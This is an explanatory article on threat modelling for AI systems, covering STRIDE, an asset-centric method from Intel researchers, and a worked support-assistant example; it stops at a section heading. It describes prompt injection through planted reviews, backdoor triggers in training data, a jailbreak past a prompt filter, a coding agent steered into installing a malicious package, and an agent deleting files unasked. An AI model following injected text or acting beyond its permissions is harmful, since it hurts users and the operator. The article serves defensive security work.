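# Threat modelling for AI systems: assets, attack trees and language-model tools such as STRIDE GPT

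## What is a threat model, and how is one made?

A threat model is a structured account of a system, what could go wrong with its security, and what the people responsible for it plan to do in response. Software teams try to make one early, while changing the design only means redrawing a sketch. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, likens the practice to measuring twice and cutting once. He adds that the consequences of a bad cut are harder to see in software, because changing one interface or file format can force changes in every program that depends on it.

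Microsoft has had a written threat modelling method since 1999, and *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes how the company made it part of the development process for all its products with significant security or privacy risks. Since then, companies have started putting AI models inside ordinary software, which brings threats that the early methods did not anticipate. Tools such as STRIDE GPT also now use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from text and produces text in reply to a prompt, to write the threat model. Both developments build on the older method, which consists of four questions, a diagram and a list of six kinds of threat.

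### The four questions

Adam Shostack, who ran the threat modelling process at Microsoft and now teaches the subject, reduces the work to four questions:

1. "What are we working on?" A sketch of the system usually serves as the answer.
2. "What can go wrong?" This is the search for threats.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" Here the team decides how to respond to each threat.
4. "Did we do a good job?" The team looks back at its own work.

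People often change the first question to "What are we building?", but Shostack objects to this. He argues that it leads teams to analyse the whole product, including old parts where changes are expensive and cause long arguments. Asking what they are working on keeps teams focused on the parts that are still cheap to change. This narrower question can miss threats that appear only where parts interact, but Shostack responds that a wider analysis produces a smaller share of findings that anyone can act on.

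In answer to the third question, a team can mitigate a threat (make it less likely or less harmful), eliminate it, accept it, or transfer it to someone else, for example through insurance. Engineers tend to forget elimination. Shostack gives the example of a sign-up form that collects photographs of identity documents. If the company never looks at the photographs again, it can stop collecting them and will no longer have to protect them.

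Shostack first meant the fourth question as a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether the team had found threats, filed them as bugs and fixed them. He later widened it to cover whether the work was effective and worth the time. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by a group of practitioners, softened the wording to "a good enough job", which helps beginners, though Shostack doubts that anyone can say what good enough is. In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 magazine article, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues on Microsoft's security staff conceded that there were no well-established ways to measure the quality of a threat model. The lack of such measures matters much more when a machine can produce threat models in seconds.

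### Asset, threat, vulnerability, control

Some security people use "threat" to mean the attacker, and others use it to mean the thing that might go wrong. The second sense is the useful one here, and it goes back to the Microsoft engineers Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) defines a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. A threat can therefore be an accident. Kohnfelder and Garg keep the word "attack" for what a malicious intruder does.

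Take a shop that stores its customers' credit card numbers.

- The database of card numbers is an **asset**: something of value that needs protection. A file of passwords is also an asset, because it guards or leads to something else of value.
- A **threat** is that a stranger reads the card numbers.
- A **vulnerability** is a specific weakness that lets this happen, say a server that hands over any record without checking who wants it.
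- A **control** is a measure that makes the threat less likely or less harmful, such as an access check on every request.

A programmer can remove the vulnerability in an afternoon, but the threat remains for as long as the shop keeps card numbers, and next month's software update may introduce another vulnerability that exposes them. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, the Windows developer Larry Osterman calls threats permanent because they change only when the design does.

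A team can look for threats by listing its assets and asking how someone might compromise each one, by starting from likely attackers, or by starting from the software. Microsoft's method starts from the software, so it needs a diagram of it.

### Drawing the system

The usual picture is a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. An external entity, drawn as a rectangle, is anything outside the team's control, such as a person, another company's system or a web site. A process, drawn as a circle, is running code. A data store, drawn as two parallel lines, holds data at rest, such as a file or a database. A data flow, drawn as an arrow, shows data moving between the other elements. Shostack says Microsoft settled on this form because engineers learn it quickly and because many attacks on software involve data moving through the software.

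Microsoft added a fifth symbol for security work, the trust boundary, which is a dotted line where data passes between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. Shostack identifies a boundary by checking whether the two sides operate at different privilege levels. Hernan and colleagues call boundaries the most subjective part of the drawing and explain them with everyday trust. For example, you may trust your dentist with your teeth but not with your car's spark plugs.

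Their article works through an invented company, Fabrikam, that collects accounting files from its sales force and computes weekly reports. The first diagram shows data going into the analysis database but nobody reading it. Readers belong in the diagram because they provide a route to the data, even though the customer had not mentioned them and a designer might call them out of scope. Hernan and colleagues therefore set a rule that every store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it. Their second rule is that data never moves directly from a person's head to a disk, so a process must always stand between the two. The corrected diagram also treats everything on the salespeople's laptops as external, without showing what happens there, because an attacker with a laptop need not run the company's program on it.

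Real diagrams get large. At Microsoft in 2008 they typically held between 10 and 150 elements, not counting the boundaries.

### STRIDE

Once the team has a diagram, it has to work out what can go wrong. Kohnfelder and Garg offered a checklist of six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE, in an internal Microsoft journal on 1 April 1999. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, the article did not become public for more than a decade, though by then the method had spread well beyond the company. Each kind of threat violates one property that a secure system should have. The pairings below come from Microsoft's teaching material, which Shostack published in *STRIDE chart* (2007) for developers who had trouble getting from a diagram to a set of threats.

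| Threat | Property it violates | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone or something passes for another | A copy of a login page collects passwords |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes data or code without the right to | An intruder alters a message on its way across a network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Someone acts and can plausibly deny it | A customer denies placing an order, and no log proves otherwise |
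| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Data reaches someone who should not see it | A stranger reads a customer list |
| Denial of service | Availability | Users cannot get the service, or get less of it | A flood of requests crashes a web site |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Someone gains powers they should not have | An anonymous visitor runs commands on the server |

Teams using only the checklist still had to brainstorm, which even experts did unevenly. Shostack credits the remedy to Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, who went through security flaws in the public CVE list and in the records of Microsoft's response centre. They found that each type of element in the diagram tends to attract some of the six kinds of threat and not others. Microsoft turned this into a table and called the technique STRIDE per element. The same table appears in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated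 threat descriptions*, a 2025 workshop talk by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues.

| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E | Threats per element |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | 2 |
| Process | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
| Data flow | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 |
| Data store | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 |

Repudiation also applies, but only if the data store is a log, because people who want to deny something have a reason to delete the record of it.

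An empty cell means that Microsoft seldom saw that combination in the flaws it had to patch, not that it cannot occur. Shostack did not claim that the table holds everywhere, and he invited other organisations to change it. One of his examples is information disclosure by an external entity, which has a blank cell even though he thought it a fair description of some privacy problems.

### A worked example: the support assistant

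Suppose a shop puts a support assistant on its website. When a customer types a question, the application looks up relevant passages in a store of help documents, combines them with the question into a prompt, and sends the prompt to a language model. The model's reply goes back to the application, which shows it to the customer. Engineers call this use of retrieved documents in the prompt retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

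The diagram has one external entity, two processes, one data store and five flows. Applying the table to each gives the following.

| Element | Type | STRIDE letters | Candidate threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer (the user) | External entity | S, R | 2 |
| Application | Process | all six | 6 |
| Language model | Process | all six | 6 |
| Document store | Data store | T, I, D | 3 |
| Question, user to application | Data flow | T, I, D | 3 |
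| Answer, application to user | Data flow | T, I, D | 3 |
| Prompt, application to model | Data flow | T, I, D | 3 |
| Reply, model to application | Data flow | T, I, D | 3 |
| Passages, store to application | Data flow | T, I, D | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **32** |

This gives 2 + 12 + 3 + 15 = 32 candidate threats, and listing them took no knowledge of shops or language models. People with little training can therefore use the technique, and two teams with the same diagram will get the same list. But because the list is made without that knowledge, it is of little use as it stands. Slides by Verreydt and colleagues show raw entries such as "User can be spoofed" and "P1 can be tampered with". Osterman counted at least 18 threats for a diagram he called tiny and wrote that many or most of them were not meaningful. For example, if a programming interface serves every caller alike, it makes no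 difference that one caller can pose as another.

The first threat on the support assistant's list, spoofing the customer, shows the problem. Spoofing is certainly possible, but it doesn't matter if the assistant only explains opening hours and return policies. If the assistant can also look up a customer's orders, spoofing is one of the most serious threats on the list. The diagram looks identical in both cases, so someone who knows the business has to say which one applies.

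The priority of a data flow also depends on where the data travels. The passages move from the document store to the application, perhaps inside the shop's own servers. Hernan and colleagues report a standing disagreement about such flows, in which a theorist would say that nothing inside a trust boundary needs attention and a practitioner would say that anything can fail. They resolve it by giving more effort to the more exposed flows. The prompt may be one of these. If another company hosts the model, every address or card number that a customer types into the chat window crosses a trust boundary between the application and the model.

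Some lines overlap. An impostor who poses as the application can collect customers' details, so spoofing can also cause disclosure, and a single control may deal with both. Hernan and colleagues welcome a little redundancy of this kind and advise against tracing every follow-on consequence. Other lines need rewording to make sense. For example, "The language model can repudiate actions" is clearer as a question about whether the shop's records can show which prompt and passages produced an answer that a customer complains is harmful.

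The list can also be too short. The diagram shows nobody writing the help documents, which breaks the Fabrikam rule that every store needs a writer. Adding a staff member (2 threats), an upload program (6) and the two flows that connect them to the store (6) brings the total to 46. These additions matter because anyone who can write to that store can put text into the model's prompt.

Even when the diagram is complete, STRIDE per element can miss threats because it examines one shape at a time. Hernan and colleagues admit they cannot show that parts which are safe on their own stay safe when combined. In their experience, threats often appear only when parts are combined, because the larger system breaks an assumption that the smaller one relied on.

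### What an AI model adds

Many of the threats to the support assistant would apply to any web application. In *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) stress that systems with a language model inherit the threats of common software and add new ones. As an example of an inherited threat, they cite ChatGPT, where a problem in an open-source component, unrelated to the model, exposed the names, email addresses and payment details of active users.

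The first of the new threats arise because a language model gets its behaviour from training. Programmers write the rules of an ordinary process, and a reviewer can read them, but no line of code sets out how a model will treat an angry customer. Instead, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model predicts its training text well. An attacker can therefore try to change the model's behaviour by tampering with its training data, which is called data poisoning. Training data can also leak, because models memorise parts of it. If a company trains a model further on its own files, a step called fine-tuning, pieces of those files may later appear in the model's answers.

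Models also do not reliably give the same answer twice. An unchanged program that passes a check today will pass it tomorrow, but a model may not. Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* argues that a team can offer only statistical assurance about a model, with wide uncertainty. This makes the fourth question in particular harder to answer, because one successful test of a control proves less than it would for an ordinary program.

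Prompt injection is the threat that fits STRIDE worst. It is text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. It resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model, however, receives its instructions and data as one stream of ordinary language, and it is designed to follow instructions written that way. Infosecurity Magazine concludes that complete mitigation of prompt injection is unlikely.

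An attacker can target the support assistant without talking to the model. Suppose the document store includes customer reviews, and one review tells the assistant to send people to a false refund page. The application retrieves the review, as it should, and puts it in the prompt. The closest match among the 32 candidates is tampering with the document store, but the shop invited people to write reviews. A method that goes element by element can miss this attack, because every flow carries what it was meant to carry and the harm comes from the combination. An experienced modeller will still find it by following untrusted text through the diagram to see where it ends up.

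As drawn, the assistant can only produce text, so elevation of privilege against the model means little, since it has no powers for anyone to take over. If the shop lets it issue refunds, it becomes an AI agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can act as well as answer. A sentence in a stranger's review could then move the shop's money with the application's own rights. This is why the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, tells developers to plan for failure. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the aim of the OWASP project leads: "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". For the refund tool, that could mean a low limit on each payment and a person who approves anything above it.

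Some harm needs no attacker. The assistant may invent a generous refund policy that customers then rely on. An agent may delete files without being asked, as security staff fear OpenClaw will. The 1999 definition, "malicious or otherwise", covers both cases, but STRIDE's six categories are easy to apply without noticing them, because each describes someone gaining, changing or blocking something they should not. Shostack's second question is broader than STRIDE, so a team that uses only the checklist to answer it will miss these threats.

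### The threat catalogues

Teams do not have to think of every attack themselves, because several organisations publish lists of known ones. One such list is ATT&CK, published by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It describes what real intruders do in company networks, on phones and in industrial control systems. The current version dates from October 2026, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone, with new entries on attacks that target or use AI.

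MITRE ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI systems. It began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and took its present name in 2021. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that a recent joint project with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, with a focus on language models and agents. NIST, the US standards institute, is developing its own taxonomy. Its draft, published on 9 November, concentrates on attacks on agentic systems and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

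While MITRE collects techniques, OWASP ranks risks. The August 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications puts prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency (a model with more power to act than it should have) third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The rest, in order, are supply chain risks, poisoning of data or models, unbounded consumption (use that exhausts computing resources or runs up costs), misinformation, exposure of hidden context meant only for the model, weaknesses in the databases used for retrieval, and careless handling of the model's output. Excessive agency and misinformation include harms that occur without an attacker, which STRIDE leaves out.

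The ranking deserves some caution. Earlier editions were based only on practitioners' votes. In this one, Help Net Security reports, the vote counted for 75% and a record of 6,639 real incidents for the rest. Prompt injection came first although the record contains few cases of it. OWASP attributes the small number to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to block the attack that few successes reach the public databases. This may well be right, but there would also be few recorded cases if the risk were smaller than practitioners believe. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, and it rose two places.

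According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, which covers autonomous systems. The leads of the LLM list say the agentic list starts to apply when a model gains tools to call and memory that lasts between sessions. The support assistant as drawn falls under the LLM list, but if it had the refund tool, its designers would need both lists.

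## How does threat modelling that starts from assets work for AI?

To work out which entries in these catalogues apply to its own product, a team can start by listing its system's assets, the things in it that are valuable. The team then works out what an attacker could do to each asset and checks which known attacks those abilities would allow. Researchers at Intel proposed this bottom-up method in 2025 as an alternative to top-down analysis, which traces each attack through the system from the attacker's preparations to the final damage. They argued that top-down analysis cannot keep up with AI products because new attacks appear too quickly. Outside companies also often supply the models and datasets, so the team cannot look inside everything it would have to trace.

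Listing what you value is an old way to think about security. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* compares it with deciding what to protect in your house. In OCTAVE Allegro, a general method published in 2007 by SEI, a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University, an organisation decides how it will measure risk, profiles its information assets, lists the places that hold them, and only later looks for threats. Others had applied the idea to AI before Intel did. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022) presents a method it calls "asset-centered", and *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) presents a tool called ThreatFinderAI. The Intel researchers' claim to offer the first bottom-up approach for AI is therefore too broad. Their graded scale of attackers' abilities, which is precise enough for a program to compare with a list of attacks, does seem to be new.

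### Eight kinds of asset

To steal encrypted customer records, an attacker must be able to read both the records and the key. The key is an asset only because it protects the records, but a threat model that omits it will miss half the attack. The Intel researchers describe every attack this way, as a list of assets and what the attacker must be able to do with each.

Two teams can share such descriptions only if they mean the same thing by each asset, so the researchers drew up a standard list of eight asset types.

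| Asset type | Examples | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A user's question, retrieved context, descriptions of tools and results from them | Nothing by nature, though often another model's output |
| Outputs | Generated text, error messages, requests to tools | Inputs, weights, activations |
| Output details or explanations | The sources behind a RAG answer, a classifier's confidence scores | Inputs, outputs, weights, activations |
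| Dataset | Encoded and labelled raw data, other datasets | The raw data that goes into it |
| Model parameters | Weights, activations, updates | Training data, validation results and, for activations, inputs |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | Pass marks, company policies | The validation dataset |
| Validation or monitoring results | Statistics, recommended actions | The criteria and, for monitoring, the model's inputs and outputs |
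| Hyperparameters | Model architecture, learning rate, rules for selecting data | Validation and monitoring results |

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and activations are the values a model computes from them for a particular input. Hyperparameters are settings for the model's design and training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

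Most teams would think of the dataset and the model without help, so the lower rows of the list are the most useful. Few people would call the pass mark for data checks an asset, but an attacker who loosens those checks can let poisoned examples into a dataset without touching the dataset itself. The last column shows indirect attacks of this kind.

An asset can be open to different abuses at different stages. The researchers consider data collection, training, and running the finished model. Data collection requires write access to the dataset, but training only requires read access, so a team can block writes during training without losing anything. A company usually runs the finished model without the training data, but some of that data remains because the model has memorised it.

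### Nine abilities

Security people traditionally classify harm to an asset as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Intel researchers found this too coarse for AI, so they split confidentiality into four degrees of reading and integrity into four degrees of writing. They did not divide availability.

| Ability | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| **Reading** | |
| Inspect | Read the asset |
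| Partially inspect | Read some of it |
| Indirectly inspect | Learn about it from side effects or from a related asset |
| Monitor | The weakest degree of visibility, ranked below indirect inspection |
| **Writing** | |
| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part of it, without constraint |
| Make limited changes | Change only some of it, or change it under a constraint, such as having to escape notice |
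| Influence | Affect it indirectly, usually through a related asset |
| Contribute | Add to it without being able to read the rest |
| **Availability** | |
| Withhold | Keep others from using it, for example by deleting it |

The researchers single out "contribute" as especially common and damaging in AI. In ordinary software, an intruder who can write to a file can often read it too. AI systems, however, routinely mix material from strangers with material those strangers never see. A company that trains its model on customers' uploads lets every customer add to its dataset, which is all the access an attacker needs to poison it. Prompt injection works the same way. An attacker who writes a malicious web page cannot see what a user has asked an assistant, but if the assistant reads the page, it processes the attacker's text alongside the user's request.

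An attacker with a strong ability also has weaker ones. One who can make arbitrary changes to an asset has every other ability in the table except monitoring. That includes withholding, because they can delete the asset. An attacker who can make limited changes can also influence the asset, contribute to it and read part of it. One who can contribute gains only influence over their own additions and an indirect view of them. The rules are deliberately conservative, so a defender starts with too many abilities on the list and has to justify removing any.

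Attackers can also turn a weak ability into a stronger one. In one attack on neural networks, the attacker inspects a model indirectly by timing its responses, then uses the timings to work out its architecture, which amounts to reading it. The defender can prevent this by writing code that takes the same time whatever the architecture.

### From the part to the whole

Attackers usually get hold of only part of a dataset or prompt, and the team has to decide how much that part matters. Suppose a company builds a dataset from two sources. An attacker controls one of them, but people inspect the data while labelling it, so the attacker's changes must be hard to spot. The attacker can therefore make only limited changes to this source and has no access to the other, which the company trusts, but can still contribute to the combined dataset.

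The same reasoning works for prompts. Many assistants receive descriptions of the tools they may use along with the user's question. An attacker who can rewrite one of those descriptions at will has unlimited control of that component, but can't see the user's question and can only contribute to the prompt as a whole. A stranger who writes a product review is in the same position with the shop's support assistant. They control every word of the review but know nothing about the customer whose prompt it will enter. Contributing to the prompt is a weaker ability than controlling one component, but it's still enough to hijack the answer.

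Access to one asset can also give an attacker indirect access to others. Someone who can add to the training data can influence the weights, and through them the answers. A customer who can only type questions and read replies can enter any input and inspect the outputs, and so can indirectly inspect both the weights and the training data. With enough questions, an attacker may be able to build a working copy of the model. When one model's output becomes another's input, as when a language model drafts an answer and a separate model screens it, an attacker who influences the first model can also influence the second.

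Some steps stop this spread. A process that checks a dataset loads it but has no reason to save it again, so changes that an intruder makes inside that process disappear when it ends. Training code often alters examples while it runs, for instance by cropping or rotating images, and those changes disappear too. A team can also design a system to stop the spread. If the system sends its reply to the user before a separate process logs it, an intruder in the logging process can read the reply but cannot change what the user sees.

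### The method, step by step

The Intel researchers organise the work in five steps.

1. **Map the abilities inside the product.** For each stage, the team lists the assets and records what each vulnerability would let an attacker do to them.
2. **State assumptions about everything that comes from outside.** The team records what an attacker may already have done to a bought-in model or dataset, and why it believes this.
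3. **Describe known attacks by their requirements.** For each attack, someone writes down the assets involved and the weakest ability over each that would be enough.
4. **Match.** An attack is in scope if the abilities from steps 1 and 2 cover everything it requires.
5. **Choose controls** for the attacks in scope.

Step 1 needs no expertise in AI attacks, which the researchers count among the method's main benefits. For a camera that collects training images, a hardware engineer can see that someone might alter the scene in front of the lens, disable the sensor or exploit its driver. The engineer records disabling the sensor as withholding and the other two as limited changes. In the researchers' example, a hardware specialist knows that a physical fault in a chip could briefly alter a model's weights while it runs. The specialist may never have heard of evasion attacks, in which an attacker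 makes a model misjudge an input, but the matching step will connect the fault to them. If the answer depends on whether the attacker is, say, an insider or a remote customer, the team records each case separately.

Step 2 is difficult because the shop cannot inspect the company that trained its model. The pessimistic assumption that an attacker controlled everything there would put nearly every attack in scope and make the exercise useless. The researchers let the team narrow this assumption if it can justify doing so with records of where the model and its data came from, the producer's reputation, or the model's wide use and study by outsiders. Since these assumptions concern how the producer made the model, two products that use the same model can share them.

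Judging how far to trust a supplier is the most subjective part of the method. A good reputation is a reason to expect care, but a careful company can still train its model on web pages that anyone can edit. Two teams that judge the same supplier differently will produce different lists of threats, and no later step will show which team was right. But each team will have written down its assumption, so others can challenge it.

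For the support assistant, the results of steps 1 and 2 might begin like this.

| Asset | Attacker | Ability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Author of a review | Contribute | The application may add the review to another customer's prompt |
| Inputs | Customer | Contribute | The customer writes the question, but the application adds passages the customer cannot see |
| Outputs | Customer | Inspect | The application shows customers the replies to their own questions |
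| Model parameters | Customer | Indirectly inspect | Replies reveal something about the weights |
| Model maker's dataset | Customer | Indirectly inspect | The model may repeat text it has memorised |
| Model maker's dataset | Anyone with a web site | Contribute (assumed) | The shop does not know which pages the maker trained on |

The researchers call this record the adversary's footprint. Indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious text arrives in a document, requires an attacker who can contribute to the inputs, so the first row puts the review attack in scope. STRIDE per element can miss this attack, but the footprint includes it because it records what a stranger can add to a prompt, even when the shop invites them to.

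In step 4 the comparison is mechanical. Write F for the footprint, a set of pairs of asset and ability, and R(t) for the requirements of attack t, which are pairs of the same kind. Then:

*t* is in scope if, for every pair (*a*, *c*) in R(*t*), F contains a pair (*a*, *c′*) where *c′* is the same as *c* or implies it.

If any requirement is unmet, the program marks the attack as out of scope and records what was missing. The Intel researchers say they have built an engine that does this. Their published procedure calls for teams to consider different attackers, but the matching routine checks only that the required abilities are present, not that one attacker has them all. An insider who can add training data and a customer who can alter inputs would together match an attack that neither could carry out alone. This errs on the side of caution, and the two could collude, but someone has to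 review the matches before acting on them.

The control in step 5 does not have to fix the original weakness. If an attack on a self-driving car would make its image classifier misread the road, the makers might find retraining too expensive and instead compare the classifier's output with readings from a laser sensor.

### Breaking down a backdoor attack

The researchers work through step 3 with a backdoor attack, in which an attacker secretly trains a model to misbehave whenever its input contains a particular trigger. The target is an image classifier that blocks offensive advertisements. The attacker chooses a trigger, perhaps a pattern of visual noise too faint for people to notice, and gets it into some of the training images labelled "benign". The classifier learns to associate the pattern with harmless images. The attacker then adds the pattern to a racist advertisement, which passes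 the filter and reaches millions of people.

The attacker therefore needs abilities over two assets, the training data and the inputs to the finished model. For the training data, the researchers compare four techniques from the literature:

- Add the trigger to images in a public dataset that the victim later uses. The changes must be invisible, so this takes limited changes.
- Alter images on the victim's own systems, during collection or in storage. This also takes limited changes.
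- Alter images at the moment of training, for example through a compromised software library. Nobody normally reviews the data at this point, so the attacker can make arbitrary changes.
- Submit innocent-looking images with the trigger to a system that collects new training data. The attacker needs no access to anyone else's images and no foothold in the victim's systems. This takes only the ability to contribute.

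The knowledge base records the weakest ability that is enough for the attack, which is "contribute". For the inputs, the attacker must be able to add the trigger without changing the rest of the picture, which the researchers record as limited changes.

The attack fails if the attacker cannot affect the training data to plant a backdoor, or cannot place an advertisement to use it, perhaps because the space costs too much. The advertising company can therefore deal with the attack at whichever step is cheaper to defend.

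Recording the weakest ability takes care. If the analysts had looked only at the first two techniques, they would have written "make limited changes" for the training data. A company exposed only through a form where users upload new images would then have wrongly ruled the attack out of scope.

The entry for inputs has a similar problem when applied to a language model. In the support assistant, the customer can only contribute to the prompt, because the application adds its own passages. Read strictly, the recorded requirement of limited changes is not met, so the program would rule the backdoor out. But if the trigger is a phrase, the customer only has to add text. A knowledge base that covers language models needs a separate entry for this variant, with "contribute" as the requirement for both assets.

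### What the reversal saves

The case for working bottom-up rather than top-down is mostly that it saves labour. Suppose a team has found 30 vulnerabilities and its catalogue lists 200 attacks. To learn whether any vulnerability could serve as a step in any attack, people working top-down may have to consider up to 6,000 pairings. Working bottom-up, they assess the 30 vulnerabilities against the asset list, somebody breaks down the 200 attacks, and a program does the pairing. When a new attack appears, the team does not have to reassess its vulnerabilities.

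The saving depends on companies sharing the breakdown of attacks, which they can do because it isn't specific to any product. A team that had to do all 200 by itself would lose much of the saving.

The Intel researchers write that defenders will benefit most from combining attack lists with analysis that starts from assets, and they suggest that MITRE ATLAS and similar catalogues could add asset requirements to their entries. Top-down analysis is still better for understanding one attack in depth, because ATLAS gives the order of an intruder's steps and the footprint does not. *MATRA* (2026), a method for AI agents that also starts from assets, combines the two approaches by having practitioners decide which harms matter most before they consult published attack lists.

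### The case studies

The researchers apply the method to Enterprise RAG, an open-source system that answers employees' questions from company documents. It collects files, email, chat and technical databases and converts the text into vectors, lists of numbers that let a computer find passages with similar meanings. When an employee asks a question, the system retrieves passages, ranks them and gives the best ones to a language model. A login layer and a gateway control access, and a filter called LLM Guard screens each prompt before it reaches the model and each reply afterwards.

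The researchers list seven assets: the company's documents, the model that produces the vectors, the vector database, the language model, its fine-tuning data, users' questions and the generated answers. They distinguish between attackers who can read the database, those who can rewrite it and those who can only add entries. They name the gateway, the filter and the database as possible weak points. To jailbreak the system (get answers the filter should block), an attacker would have to craft questions, get past the filter and receive the unfiltered reply. The researchers conclude that the documents and the database are strongly protected and that effort should go into the filter, because clever wording could defeat it.

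That shows someone can describe a realistic system in these terms. It is weak evidence that the method finds more threats than another method would, or finds them faster. The researchers report no attack on the running system, no comparison with a STRIDE analysis or an attack list, and no trial by another team. A security engineer would also have predicted their main finding, that clever prompts can get past a filter, without the exercise.

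The case study does not test the matching step either. One of the three jailbreak requirements is the ability to bypass LLM Guard, but LLM Guard is not among the seven assets and bypassing is not among the nine abilities. The requirement also comes close to describing a successful attack. A summary of the whole system adds "execute", which is not one of the nine abilities either. A program could not match these entries against a knowledge base written in the standard vocabulary, and the researchers report no attack that the analysis ruled out.

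Their second example is more instructive because it follows an attack through ordinary software. They consider an agent that writes, compiles and debugs Rust programs. The company keeps some of its code packages in a private store. An attacker learns the name of one, publishes a malicious package under the same name in the public store, and then uses a crafted prompt to steer the agent into using it. The agent adds the package to the project's settings file without specifying which store to use. The build tool looks in the public store, downloads the malicious package and runs it with the project's rights.

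The attacker needs write access to the settings file, the ability to start a build, influence over the code the model writes, and knowledge of the company's package names. The agent can already edit the file and start the build, so the attacker only has to steer it. A review of the build tool alone might well miss this, since the tool is simply following its settings. The researchers' proposed remedies include a wrapper that forces the build tool to use the private store and a person who approves every change to the list of packages. The example has only been described on paper, but it makes a better case for the method than Enterprise RAG does, because no single asset in it looks dangerous.

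### Are assets the right place to start?

Adam Shostack has argued for years that threat modelling should not start from assets. In O'Reilly's *Strategies for Threat Modeling*, a chapter of his book, he writes that software is usually a more suitable focus than assets or attackers. In *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, Shostack (2014) quotes the book's reason, that "There's no direct line from assets to threats". A team that has listed its assets still needs another method to find out what could go wrong with them. He accepts that assets may help the team rank threats afterwards, but doesn't see that as a reason to start with them.

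Shostack illustrates the point with a retail bank. The asset is money, which moves only in the general ledger, but nearly every system the bank runs can reach the ledger, from the web site to the software that calculates tax. A team that traces all the routes to the money ends up drawing a model of the software anyway, and it pays extra for people who can explain how the business works. Gunnar Peterson, a security consultant who reviewed Shostack's book, disagreed. He wrote that in a bank or a hospital, discussing accounts and confidential data involves more of the organisation and ties threats to business harm. Shostack replied that the right starting point depends on who is doing the modelling, and that people who know the software should start with the software.

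The Intel method meets part of this objection. Its list of attacks and their requirements connects assets to threats, which Shostack found missing, and its standard asset types give a team a starting point. But his bank example still applies. To say what an attacker could do to a dataset, the team must know which programs touch it and where their weak points are. In the Intel procedure, the team finds those weak points "through existing security analysis", which in practice means someone has already diagrammed the software and looked for threats in it. Shostack is right about where to begin, and the Intel method is best treated as a second pass over the results of that analysis.

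Shostack also objects to the word "asset" itself. In *Assets, Again*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he notes that it can mean things you want to protect, things attackers want, or stepping stones to either. Defenders tend to list only what they value themselves. *The Asset Trap*, on the same blog, discusses the Russian intrusion into US government networks through the software supplier SolarWinds. Journalists worried about nuclear secrets and vaccine data. Shostack guessed that the intruders most wanted the keys that mail servers use to sign outgoing email, because with them they could forge messages from officials that would pass every check. He did not claim to know, and he used the example to show that a defender's guess about what is valuable can lead them to protect the wrong thing.

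A standard list protects against some of this, because it includes validation criteria and hyperparameters whether or not the company values them. But all eight types on the list are specific to AI, so it omits the signing keys. It also omits the package-store credentials in the researchers' own Rust example, which they had to add by hand. Reputation is missing too, and Shostack would approve of that, since he sees "a chasm" between such intangible assets and threats anyone can mitigate.

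The method also depends on its knowledge base. It cannot put an attack in scope if nobody has described it, and a mistake in one entry affects every product that relies on that entry. The Intel researchers were still building their knowledge base when they published. MITRE keeps adding techniques to ATLAS, and for each one someone has to work out the minimum ability an attacker needs. Every catalogue has this problem, though, and the researchers' footprint keeps some value without one. If it shows that an outsider can read the training data, the team can foresee the theft without a catalogue.

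The nine abilities all belong to an attacker, so a team that works only from the footprint will leave out accidents, such as the invented refund policy, even if the entries improve. A team that works only from STRIDE leaves out accidents in much the same way.

NIST's guide to risk assessment sensibly resolves the disagreement over where to start by advising a second starting point. An analysis can start from threats, from assets and impacts, or from vulnerabilities. Each approach weighs the same factors in a different order, but the starting point can bias the result and leave some risks unfound. For an AI product, this suggests drawing a diagram of the software first, then working out what a stranger could read, change or add in each of the eight assets.

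## How well do threat modelling methods made for AI work in practice?

Two older asset-based methods for AI have a longer record than Intel's. STRIDE-AI's inventors applied it to a solar-energy company's system in 2021. Seven people have tried ThreatFinderAI, a tool from 2024, on a real design, and another research group has compared it with two rival methods.

### STRIDE-AI: from failures to threats

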